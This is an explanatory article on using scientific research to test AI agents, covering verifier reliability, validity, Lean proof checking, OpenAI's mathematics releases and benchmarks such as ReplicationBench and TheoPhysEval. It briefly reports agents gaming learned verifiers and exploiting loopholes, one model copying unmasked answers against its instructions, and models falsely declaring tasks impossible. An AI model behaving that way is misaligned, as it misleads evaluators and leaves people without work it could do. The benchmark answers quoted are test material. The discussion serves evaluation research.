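# Scientific research as a testbed for autonomous AI agents

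## Why scientific research is used to test AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and acts over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter, with little or no human help. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in and produces text. The software that turns it into an agent, called a scaffold, runs the model's commands, returns the results, and stores its memory and instructions. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts that recur in scaffolds for scientific work: literature search, execution of tools and generated code, several agents with different roles (one usually a critic), repeated revision in response to the critic, a memory or shared notebook and, in a minority of systems, control of laboratory hardware.

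Developers and evaluators often test autonomous AI agents on scientific research. They do this in a testbed, a controlled setting for developing or comparing agents. Every testbed needs a verifier, meaning whatever determines whether a result counts as correct. The verifier can be a program that checks proofs, a physical experiment, or a human judge.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as a system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. A chatbot that a scientist steers at every step does not qualify. Machines that do research are older than language models. Ding and colleagues trace them to the "Robot Scientist" program, which in 2004 automated the full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genetics. In 2009 its successor, Adam, became the first machine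 to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Those systems logged their hypotheses in machine-readable form, so anyone could audit a claim afterwards. Agents built on language models attempt a much wider range of work, usually without that built-in record, so somebody else has to check their results.

### The parts of a testbed

For example, the makers of a testbed who want to know whether an agent can analyse environmental data might write a task about an imaginary lake.

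| Part | In the lake task |
|---|---|
| Question | How fast did the lake's surface warm from 1990 to 2020, in °C per decade? |
| Materials | A table of monthly temperatures, and the measuring station's maintenance log |
| Tools | A Python interpreter, without internet access |
| Budget | Two hours, five dollars of model use, one submission |
| Reference answer | 0.20, worked out by the makers |
| Scoring rule | Pass if the submitted number lies within 0.03 of the reference answer |

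The verifier here is a few lines of code that compare two numbers. The difficult part is accounting for an entry in the log, which records that staff replaced the thermometer at the start of 2005 and that the new one reads 0.4 °C too high. An agent that fits a straight line through the raw readings will get about 0.40 °C per decade and fail, because a jump of 0.4 °C halfway through three decades adds 1.5 × 0.4 ÷ 3 = 0.20 to the slope. An agent that reads the log, subtracts 0.4 from the later readings and fits the line again gets 0.20 and passes. The makers would probably also run the plain line fit and publish its score as a baseline, so that readers can see how well a method with no judgement does.

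If the makers of a test want a written report instead of a number, they need a rubric, a list of specific conditions that a grader checks one by one. The rubric might require the report to mention the new thermometer and to give the uncertainty of the trend. The grader may be a person or a second AI model, and any mistakes the grader makes affect the score.

Changing any part of the testbed can change what the score means. With internet access, an agent asked about a real lake might find the published trend and copy it. With unlimited attempts, it could run the analysis fifty times and submit the most common answer. Repeating a task and taking a vote is known to raise accuracy, but it also costs more, so *AstaBench*, a suite of scientific tasks from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), measures the cost of running an agent as well as the quality of its answers. Ai2 also supplies a standard set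 of search tools, which makes differences between agents' scores less likely to result from differences in their search engines. The testbed's makers can also make mistakes. If they had overlooked the log themselves, their reference answer would be 0.40, and the testbed would fail every agent that did the analysis correctly.

### The case for science

Research has several properties that are useful for testing AI agents and rarely occur together in other work. Many research problems have a goal that can be stated in advance, such as proving a theorem or reducing a prediction error. The result is often far easier to check than to find. A proof may take years to discover, but Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a formal proof) will either verify it or return a detailed error trace within seconds.

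Scientists also publish much of their data and code, so a task maker can build a task from a finished study instead of inventing one. Some researchers have proposed astrophysics as a testbed partly for this reason. Ding and colleagues limit their survey to computational research on AI because outsiders can inspect the code, experiments and write-up, which makes claims about autonomous science easiest to observe there.

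Research projects are also long and difficult. Unlike an exam question, a project involves many decisions that depend on earlier ones, so a mistake in the first hour can spoil work done much later. Research also has no obvious upper limit on difficulty. Even after agents have solved every problem with a known solution, open problems will remain, and these have no published answers that a model could have memorised. Solutions to open problems are also valuable in themselves, unlike the answer to a puzzle that has already been solved.

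Overall, this is a good argument, but it applies to some sciences much more than others. Bisht and colleagues contrast mathematics, where a proof assistant can check a proof in seconds, with materials science. Calculating a compound's stability from quantum mechanics takes hours and gives only a proxy, while trying to make the compound can take months and yield a result that still needs interpretation. They doubt claims of autonomy in the natural sciences but do not dispute them in mathematics.

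Bisht and colleagues also object to how people pick the problems. They describe a "McNamara fallacy", in which institutions measure what is easy to measure and end up treating the rest as unimportant. Their running example is the search for solid electrolytes, the materials that carry ions through solid-state batteries. An agent can look for compounds with high ionic conductivity, but before it starts, somebody has already decided that conductivity matters more for now than ease of manufacture or stability where the materials meet. As evidence of a broader effect, they cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, which found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63%. That finding is about human scientists and their tools, so it applies to testbeds only by analogy. The objection holds without it,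 because much of science lacks the stated goals, quick checks and plentiful data that make a problem convenient for testing.

A defender can reply that a test need not cover everything. The lake task leaves out choosing a question but still tests a skill that matters to anyone who works with instruments. This seems right, as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of research as a whole.

### Developing agents and measuring them

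The case for using scientific research includes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that research tasks are good for developing agents, meaning that an agent becomes better at research when it practises on them or when its developers adjust the scaffold until it does well on them. To support this claim, a developer has to compare the agent's performance before and after, on tasks that were not used for practice or tuning. The second claim is that research tasks are good for measuring agents, so that a higher score means more research ability. Testing this requires comparing scores with some outside sign of ability, across agents that nobody tuned to the test.

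A set of tasks can be good for training agents but bad for testing them, or the reverse. A thousand automatically generated variants of the lake task, a few with wrong reference answers, might make fine practice material, since an occasional grading error does little harm over a long course of training. The same errors would matter a good deal when comparing two agents whose scores differ by a few points. Forty carefully checked problems that their makers keep secret could make an excellent test, but they are too few to train on, and they would stop being a valid test once a developer trained on them.

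Machine learning has long separated development from measurement by splitting the data. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that developers can use the training set however they like and then rank the models on the test set. It also repeats a common complaint that competition for a published score invites gaming. The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical measure becomes less reliable once people compete on it. A testbed used for both development and measurement is especially vulnerable, because developers' success at raising the score makes it a worse measurement.

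### Construct validity and ecological validity

AI testers have borrowed the term "construct validity" from psychology, where it means whether a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives an example from a study of ten popular agent benchmarks. On a set of airline booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time, so a large part of any agent's score on those tasks could have come from something other than skill at booking flights.

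Caban divides the evidence for construct validity into types, which the lake task can illustrate. Content validity is how well a test covers its subject. One task about a faulty thermometer covers very little of environmental data analysis, and a hundred such tasks would cover hardly more. Criterion validity is agreement with an outside standard, such as whether agents that pass the task also do well when a working hydrologist gives them new data. Finally, scores should correlate with scores on related tests but not with scores on unrelated ones. If the pass rate on the lake task tracked an agent's skill at polite conversation, the task might be measuring something other than data analysis.

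Ecological validity is how closely the tasks resemble the work as people really do it. *Ecological Validity* (Cohen, 1995), part of a textbook on experimental methods for AI, gives the example of the tachistoscope, a device that psychologists used to study perception under tight control by showing a person an image for a tiny fraction of a second. The psychologist Ulric Neisser complained in 1976 that such displays "come very close to not existing at all" because, unlike anything people ordinarily see, they have no connection with what comes before or after them, or with anything around them. The experiments might reveal something about the mechanisms of vision but little about how people see a street.

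A test can measure an ability well without resembling the real activity, and vice versa. The tachistoscope may measure the speed of visual processing very well, though its brief flashes are unlike everyday seeing. If a testbed gives agents the disordered files of a real laboratory but scores them on the length of their reports, its tasks resemble research, but its score is almost useless as a measure of research ability.

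### The 1993 debate over simplified worlds

AI researchers have asked before whether results from an artificial setting carry over to the real one. In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, Howe and Dahlman (2002) recall that research on planning, the design of programs that work out a sequence of actions, relied for many years on Blocksworld, a toy world of stackable blocks. Researchers tired of it and called for other problems and environments, and several groups built testbeds.

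In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) presented a simulated robot that pushes tiles into holes on a changing grid. The experimenter could set how fast the world changed and how the robot divided its time between thinking and acting, to find out which way of reasoning suited which conditions. Steve Hanks worked with the Truckworld simulation. Paul Cohen's group built Phoenix, in which agents fight simulated forest fires. In *Trial by Fire*, Cohen, Greenberg and colleagues (1989) argued for using complex, changing environments and studying complete agents.

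Hanks, Martha Pollack and Cohen then wrote "Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures" in *AI Magazine*, Vol. 14 No. 4 (1993). All three had built testbeds, and they disagreed on how far results from simplified worlds carry over.

In a passage that Cohen later reprinted, Hanks judged the planning method in two experiments with Tileworld agents "feasible only because the testbed is so simple". The agent had at most four basic actions and did not have to reason about indirect effects. It got complete and perfect information without effort, and its goals were all of one form and hardly interfered with each other. Hanks allowed that such work could still be useful if some aspects of the world can be studied in isolation and the lessons still hold without the simplifications, but said that the experimenter has to show this. *The Effect of Resource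 Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue* (Walker, 1995) quotes the three things that Hanks demanded: that the result extends beyond the particular agent, world and problem; that the solution still applies when the same problem occurs in a larger and more complex world; and that the finding guides the design of a more realistic agent. Hanks thought that this was arguably the only value of experiments.

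The main argument for simple environments such as Tileworld is control. When an agent fails in a rich environment, many conditions could be the cause, whereas in Tileworld the experimenter can change one and hold the rest constant. Cohen defends this approach in a textbook, noting that scientists achieve control even in very complex biological and social experiments, largely by using random sampling to handle the factors they cannot fix. Cohen also concedes to Hanks that control should not make results irrelevant and that experimental techniques encourage bad habits. Cohen's remedy is to start with a question that researchers have a reason to ask. This is sensible advice, but it does not fully address the concern, because a result can interest other researchers and still fail to hold outside the simulation.

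In Walker's testbed, Design-World, two simulated agents plan the furnishing of a house by talking to each other. Walker ran 200 dialogues for every setting of the agents' working memory. One strategy was to state the reason along with each proposal. On the standard task, this made no significant difference when talking and thinking carried no penalty, and it hurt agents with small or large memories when the penalty for talking was high. On a variant where the agents had to agree on their reasons, the same strategy helped agents with small and medium memories even with the high penalty. A general claim that stating reasons helps would therefore not have held across tasks, even within one testbed. Walker could instead describe when it helps, which partly meets Hanks's first demand. Walker had no experiments on larger worlds or more realistic agents, only arguments and predictions, such as that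 the agents in Phoenix would benefit from similar strategies.

Later evidence from image recognition is more favourable to testbeds. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a comparison of well-known models on ImageNet, the field's standard collection of pictures, and on a different dataset named ImageNot. The ranking of the models and each model's relative improvement over earlier ones were exactly the same on both. However, both tests consist of labelling pictures, and they differ from each other much less than a short, tidy research task differs from a year in a laboratory.

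Both sides of the old argument apply to today's testbeds. *ChemWorld* (2026) is a simulated chemistry laboratory in the spirit of Tileworld. It can copy a world, keeping the same task, instruments, resources and random events but changing one hidden law. Researchers can then see whether an agent notices the change and adapts to it, which no real laboratory could test so cleanly. *ChemWorld* records 19 features of how the agent ran its experiments and, by design, does not combine them into one score. Hanks would presumably ask whether an agent that notices an altered law in the simulation would also notice an unexpected reaction in a real flask, which only physical experiments can answer.

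The objection is much weaker for computational research, because the testbed need not be a simulation. A proof that is correct in a testbed is correct anywhere, and a program that runs faster on the tester's machine really is faster, at least on that machine. Most of Hanks's list no longer fits either. An agent that writes code has far more than four actions, and its information is often incomplete, with the important fact buried in something like a maintenance log. The item about goals fits best. The makers of a testbed usually set a single, clearly stated goal, while a working scientist has several competing goals and sometimes finds out halfway through that the original question was the wrong one.

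## How a result is checked

A proof assistant's verification of a proof is far better evidence that the result is correct than an AI judge's praise for a report. Ding and colleagues rank verifiers on an eight-level ladder by soundness and resistance to gaming. A verifier is sound if a pass guarantees that the claim is true. Its resistance to gaming is how hard it is for an agent to get a pass without doing the work correctly.

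| Level | Verifier | What a pass establishes | How wrong work can pass | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof assistant | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A bug in the checker | Seconds to hours of computing |
| 2 | Executable test | The output is right on the cases tested | Untested cases, lucky guesses, loopholes | Usually seconds or minutes of computing |
| 3 | Simulator or physical experiment | The predicted result occurred | Errors in the simulator, or instruments that miss the relevant difference | Minutes to months |
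| 4 | Comparison with cited sources | The sources exist and support the statements | A mistaken source, or a conclusion that does not follow | A search and some reading |
| 5 | Learned verifier | The work resembles highly rated work | Unfamiliar work, or work tailored to the verifier | A model call |
| 6 | Expert judgment | An expert found no serious fault | Errors that the expert overlooks | Hours or days of an expert's time |
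| 7 | Agreement between agents | Several agents reached the same view | Mistakes that the agents share | Several model calls |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | The model rates the work highly | Bias towards its own output | A model call |

For most of these checks, nobody knows how often wrong work passes. Measuring the rate requires a more reliable check to find the mistakes, and if that check were easy to run, people would already be using it. The measured rates differ widely from one test to the next.

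### From executable tests to a model's opinion

The top two levels differ in how many cases a check covers. *Lean* (2026), by Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant of that name, describes an AI that translated the compression library zlib into Lean's programming language. The translation passed a test suite, which shows that it works on the inputs tested. The AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

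Wrong work can pass an executable test by luck. In the lake task, the accepted range spans 0.06 °C per decade, so an agent that picked a number at random between 0 and 0.6 would pass one time in ten. Poor test design can raise that rate. In the airline booking tasks that Caban described, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time.

A test also checks only the agent's output, not how the agent reached it. Ding and colleagues discuss agents that search for the equation behind a set of measurements. An equation passes if it predicts held-out data, which is data kept from the agent and used only for scoring. But many equations may fit the same data, so passing does not establish that an equation is the true physical law.

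A simulator is only as accurate as its equations. A physical experiment avoids that problem, but it usually takes much longer, and it shows whether something happened but not why. An agent can follow a sound protocol, get a real measurement and then invent an explanation for it.

Checking citations is a weaker test still, because a correctly cited source can be wrong. Where no outside check exists, developers often train a second model to predict whether work is good. This learned verifier takes little compute to run, but it can become unreliable on unfamiliar work without any visible sign, and an agent trained against it may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

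Experts can judge work that no program can check, but they are slow. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that require complete proofs in specialised fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says correctness there is "hard to establish without expert review". After experts commented, OpenAI said at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. One attempt that OpenAI had been confident about turned out to be wrong, and specialists were still assessing several others.

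Ding and colleagues rank experts below learned verifiers, partly because an agent can mislead a person. This order seems doubtful, since experts in First Proof caught an error that OpenAI had missed, and the survey says that agents can game learned verifiers too. The ranking is more convincing at the top and bottom than in the middle. At the bottom, agents that agree may share a mistake, and a model tends to favour its own output. Ding and colleagues cite an evaluation in which AI judges were right less than 55% of the time.

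A single project usually needs several kinds of check. An astronomy agent may choose which object to observe, and the telescope's follow-up data will show whether the choice was good, but not whether the agent interpreted the spectrum correctly. Ding and colleagues warn that readers tend to extend the credibility of the best-checked claim to the claims beside it. They also find that most research agents work in areas where the available checks come from the lower levels, with mathematics the main exception.

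### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes too many steps to be practical by hand, so mathematicians use software, and Lean is the most popular choice.

Lean is a programming language that checks proofs much as other languages check programs. Many programming languages give every piece of data a type, such as "number" or "text", and reject a program that tries to multiply a number by text. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Lean checks the proof by confirming that the object has the claimed type.

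The following code proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, rfl⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, rfl⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by ring⟩
```

The first line is the statement that if the natural numbers m and n are even, so is m + n. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r. The next two lines therefore take numbers a and b such that m = a + a and n = b + b. The last line uses a + b as the number that gives m + n when added to itself, and "ring" confirms the algebra. If the last line used a × b instead, the equation would be false in general and Lean would report an error.

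"Ring" is a tactic, a small program that finds proof steps. A mistake in a tactic does not endanger the result, because the tactic has to produce a complete proof object, which a much smaller program, the kernel, checks against the rules of logic. The kernel applies the same check whether a professor, a tactic or an AI agent wrote the proof. A reader still has to check that the code does not use the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap in a proof, or add its own axioms.

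Checking a formal proof takes little computation. Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code, and one of Lean's kernels checks all of it in about 100 seconds, as de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Very large proofs need more. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough, as he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

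Writing formal proofs used to be the laborious part of checking a result. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI produced the Fermat proof in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

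Lean very rarely accepts a wrong proof, but it has happened. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel, which the developers fixed within an hour of the report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A slightly outdated version of a second, independently written kernel also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can run a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of these under human supervision and proved it consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself but not in the compiler that translates it into machine code.

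### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

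OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but none of these three did. A formal proof would probably have exposed the error, because Lean's proof checker rejects any step that depends on a wrong sign.

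Three papers out of 722, or about 0.4%, is a minimum for the error rate, because it includes only the mistakes that somebody found within a day. Buzzard writes that nobody has yet systematically tested the Lean code in the release, though he has no reason to expect it to fail.

AI models now find proofs so cheaply that checking one by hand can easily cost more. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results, each with a Lean proof. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the model output needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 each. Paying a specialist to spend a week reading one of the papers would cost far more than $200.

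### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although no proof of it would pass.

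An expert can spot that mistake at a glance, but other statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

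This is reasonable evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, like the one with zero, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove. For example, if a definition accidentally requires a number to be both positive and negative, no such number exists, and every claim about all such numbers is trivially true.

Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the theorem in the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the same paper, so Lean has not checked the main claim. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

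The written proof can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down, and shows that the Lean proof does not follow the written argument. An AI producing code that Lean must accept can repair or replace steps along the way. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds, but the check does not establish that the written argument, which other mathematicians will read and reuse, is correct. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the general case and does not estimate how often translations go wrong in practice.

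Finally, a proof assistant's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is important. It accepts a valid proof that the sum of two even numbers is even just as it accepts one of Fermat's Last Theorem. Choosing problems that mathematicians had already posed helps make the results matter, since people had already decided that the answers were worth having. However, it leaves the skill of finding such problems untested. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the October release called it "the beginning, not the completion".

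### Final answers and faulty answer keys

Many tests in mathematics and physics check only the final answer and skip the proof. This is quicker and needs no formal statement. The best-known hard example is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The tier can still be used to identify weak models, but it can no longer separate the best ones because there are almost no points left to gain.

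*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. Each problem had to relate to current research and have a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed the setting. For example, one problem moves a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to solve it, and other experts would have needed several days before modern agents arrived.

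Answers in physics are often formulas, which people can write in many equivalent ways. An AI judge could decide whether two formulas match, but it would add errors. Chandra and colleagues instead supplied values for the quantities in each formula and asked for a number. One question originally asked for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material. The final version specifies the material and two possible axion masses and asks for two numbers.

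With web search and the ability to run code, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of $2.33 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two models with downloadable weights solved 27 and 21. Each agent had only one run, so a gap of two or three problems could be chance. No agent solved the one problem that Astra failed. It asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues admit that its wording involves "some play on the terms".

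Astra's score was lower at first because the graders had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, the mistakes turned out to be in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected them, all of the disputed answers matched. Two other questions did not fully specify their conventions, so the graders accepted every convention the agents had used.

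Errors in the answer key matter most when agents are very good. If three of the 50 reference answers had stayed wrong, a perfect agent would have scored 94%, and an agent that repeated the specialists' mistakes could have scored higher. The same three errors would hardly affect the ranking of an agent that solves half the problems, but they would be hard to notice among its many real failures.

Correcting the answer key only after a disagreement also misses any mistake that the agent and the specialist both made. Independent attempts are unlikely to produce the same wrong number with several digits. But some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the reference answers were not always independent of the agent's.

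A correct calculation is only a late step in physics research. Somebody first has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into something that a person or program can compute. Chandra and colleagues report from experience, not measurement, that current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first one proves too hard.

### Why more attempts need a better verifier

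Agents can produce far more candidate solutions than people can, which makes the verifier's error rate more important. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 candidates, of which 20 are right, and the verifier passes all 20.

| | 5% of wrong candidates pass | 0.1% of wrong candidates pass |
|---|---|---|
| Right candidates that pass | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong candidates that pass | 49 | About 1 |
| Share of passes that are right | 29% | 95% |

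If all R right candidates pass, along with a fraction f of the W wrong ones, the share of passes that are right is R ÷ (R + fW). A 5% error rate (f = 0.05) is most harmful when right answers are rare, as they are when agents make many attempts at hard problems. By contrast, if 500 of the 1,000 candidates were right, only 25 wrong ones would pass, and 95% of the passes would be right.

At the scale of OpenAI's release, a model might attempt 4,000 problems, solve 372 and give wrong solutions to the rest. A verifier that passed 5% of wrong solutions would let about 181 through, so about a third of the published results would be wrong. If it passed only 0.1% of them, about four would get through.

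Rejecting good work damages trust in a verifier's passes less than accepting bad work does. If the verifier in the table's first column also rejected two of the 20 right candidates, those two results would be lost, but the share of passes that are right would fall only from 29% to 27%.

Repeated attempts at a single problem have a similar effect. Suppose an agent cannot solve a problem but keeps trying until an answer passes the check. If the check wrongly passes 5% of incorrect answers and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 40% after ten attempts and over 99% after a hundred. If the check wrongly passes only 0.1%, the chance is about 10% after a hundred attempts.

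In practice, a verifier's errors are rarely independent. An agent that finds a loophole can use it every time, so a verifier that was right on 99.9% of ordinary work may be wrong on nearly all of that agent's work. For example, Lean's kernel had checked hundreds of thousands of theorems correctly, but that record was no protection against the false Collatz proof, which was built around the bug.

A second verifier helps if it makes different mistakes. If two verifiers each pass 5% of wrong candidates and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of wrong candidates would pass both, and the share of passes that are right would rise from 29% to 89%. Two AI judges trained on similar data are unlikely to be that independent. An expert may be independent enough, but at one day per paper, would need 69 days to check all the passes in the table's first column and find the 20 right ones. With the better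 verifier, this would take about 21 days.

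## Reproducing published papers

A published paper contains a question, a method and a result, so testbed makers can use its result as the reference answer instead of doing the research themselves. The agent then has to reach the same result. In some fields, "reproducing" a study means repeating the analysis on the original data and "replicating" it means collecting new data, but makers of AI tests often use the two words interchangeably.

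In *ReplicationBench* (2025), Ye, Yuan and colleagues turned 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks. They chose astrophysics partly because most astrophysicists do all their daily work on computers, so an agent can use the same tools as a researcher without needing a laboratory. The field also has strong standards for sharing data and code.

### From a paper to a set of tasks

Ye and colleagues invited astrophysicists to submit papers and contacted researchers who had written others to make the collection more varied. Each paper had to have passed peer review and to come with its source code and complete data. Its main findings had to include several numerical results, and a four-core computer with one graphics processor had to be able to calculate them in under six hours. If the paper reported new observations, collecting them could not be part of its methodological contribution. One author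 also had to agree to work closely with the team, and authors wrote most of the tasks.

Each paper has two to ten tasks, which together cover its main results. Of the 111 tasks, 36 require a count, an average or a similar measurement, while only five involve physical simulations or theoretical calculations. Experts rated each task's difficulty by how long a specialist who had not written the paper would need, from 1 (a few minutes) to 9 (several weeks). The average rating was 4.1.

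The agent receives the paper with the figures removed and the numerical answers masked. To mask the answers, a language model copies out the text a paragraph at a time and replaces them with placeholders, and a further check searches for any it missed. This costs less than $5 per paper. When the answers were left in, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19% to 46%, because it copied numbers that its instructions told it to compute. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not rise. Masking cannot remove answers that a model remembers from its training, but models that had to guess without running any code got fewer than 9% right.

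For each number, the paper's author sets a tolerance, like the 0.03 in the lake task, to allow for random sampling and small numerical differences. Many tasks require several numbers, and the agent gets credit only if all of them are correct, so an agent with a 90% chance of getting each of five independent numbers right would pass only 59% of the time.

The overall score is an average over papers, not tasks, so one task from a two-task paper counts five times as much as one from a ten-task paper.

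### Counting stars near the Sun

One of the easiest tasks comes from a study of how stars near the Sun move. The agent gets a table of measurements from the Gaia space telescope and has to count the stars that meet four conditions:

- The star's parallax is positive. Parallax is the small apparent shift in a star's position as the Earth goes round the Sun.
- The parallax is more than five times its measurement error.
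- The table includes the star's radial velocity, which is its speed towards or away from the Sun.
- The star is within 250 parsecs (about 815 light years) of the Sun, measured along the plane of the Milky Way.

The last condition is the easiest to get wrong. A star's distance in parsecs is 1,000 divided by its parallax in milliarcseconds, so a star with a parallax of 2.5 milliarcseconds is 400 parsecs away. If it lies 60° above the plane, its distance along the plane is 400 × cos 60° = 200 parsecs, and it belongs in the count. An agent that used the straight-line distance would leave out stars like this one, and its count would fall short of the reference answer of 864,268.

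An expert could do this in a few minutes, but one of the hardest tasks would take several weeks. The agent has to rebuild the part of Abacus, a cosmological simulation program, that calculates gravity. The program adds up the pull of nearby particles directly and uses a faster approximation for distant ones. The agent then compares its results with those of a high-precision method and reports the median error, which should be about 0.000011. Because the work produces only this one number, a single mistake can lose all the credit.

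### Results from 2025

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of the seven models that Ye and colleagues tested, averaging 22%, and o4-mini scored lowest, averaging 14%. The abstract gives the best score as under 20%, which fits the 19% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores when harder tasks count for more. All seven models date from 2025, so these results don't show how well current agents perform.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 submitted answers to 88% of the tasks, so most of its failures were wrong answers rather than missing ones. Other models often stopped early, wrongly claiming that a task was impossible or needed too much computing power.

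Some errors were hard to see. One paper is about gas flowing out of galaxies. Hydrogen light from these galaxies has a narrow component and a broad one, and the paper focuses mainly on the gas that produces the broad one. In the first task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet separated the two components fairly well. In the second, it wrote new code that fitted only one component and recorded the broad one as absent. In the last task, it combined the brightness of the broad component with a dust correction from the narrow one, which made the final estimate meaningless. A researcher who co-wrote the paper spotted this by reading the code, but many readers would have missed it.

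In *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* (2025), the project's lead author, who blogs as christine8888, explains that an early error can make nearly all the later answers wrong. This makes the scores noisy and helps explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 39% when only its best attempts counted. The grading also gives no credit for partial success. On a paper about calibrating a radio telescope, OpenAI's o3 used a different equation from the paper's and got the wrong values, though its results had roughly the right pattern. The expert who reviewed the attempt thought it had replicated the "spirit" of the task.

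A rubric could give credit for such work. christine8888 says the team decided against rubrics because it had deliberately chosen papers whose main result was an exact value, and because experts learned more about subtle mistakes by reading the agents' work directly.

### Giving the agent more or less of the answer

Other testbeds differ mainly in how much of the original study they supply. *CORE-Bench* (2024) contains 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, and supplies the papers' code. In the hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent has to install the software it needs, run the code and answer questions about the output. GPT-5 scored 26.7% on it, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). The researcher Nicholas Carlini then submitted a new scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5, which did so much better that the organisers declared on the Holistic Agent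 Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page that the test was solved.

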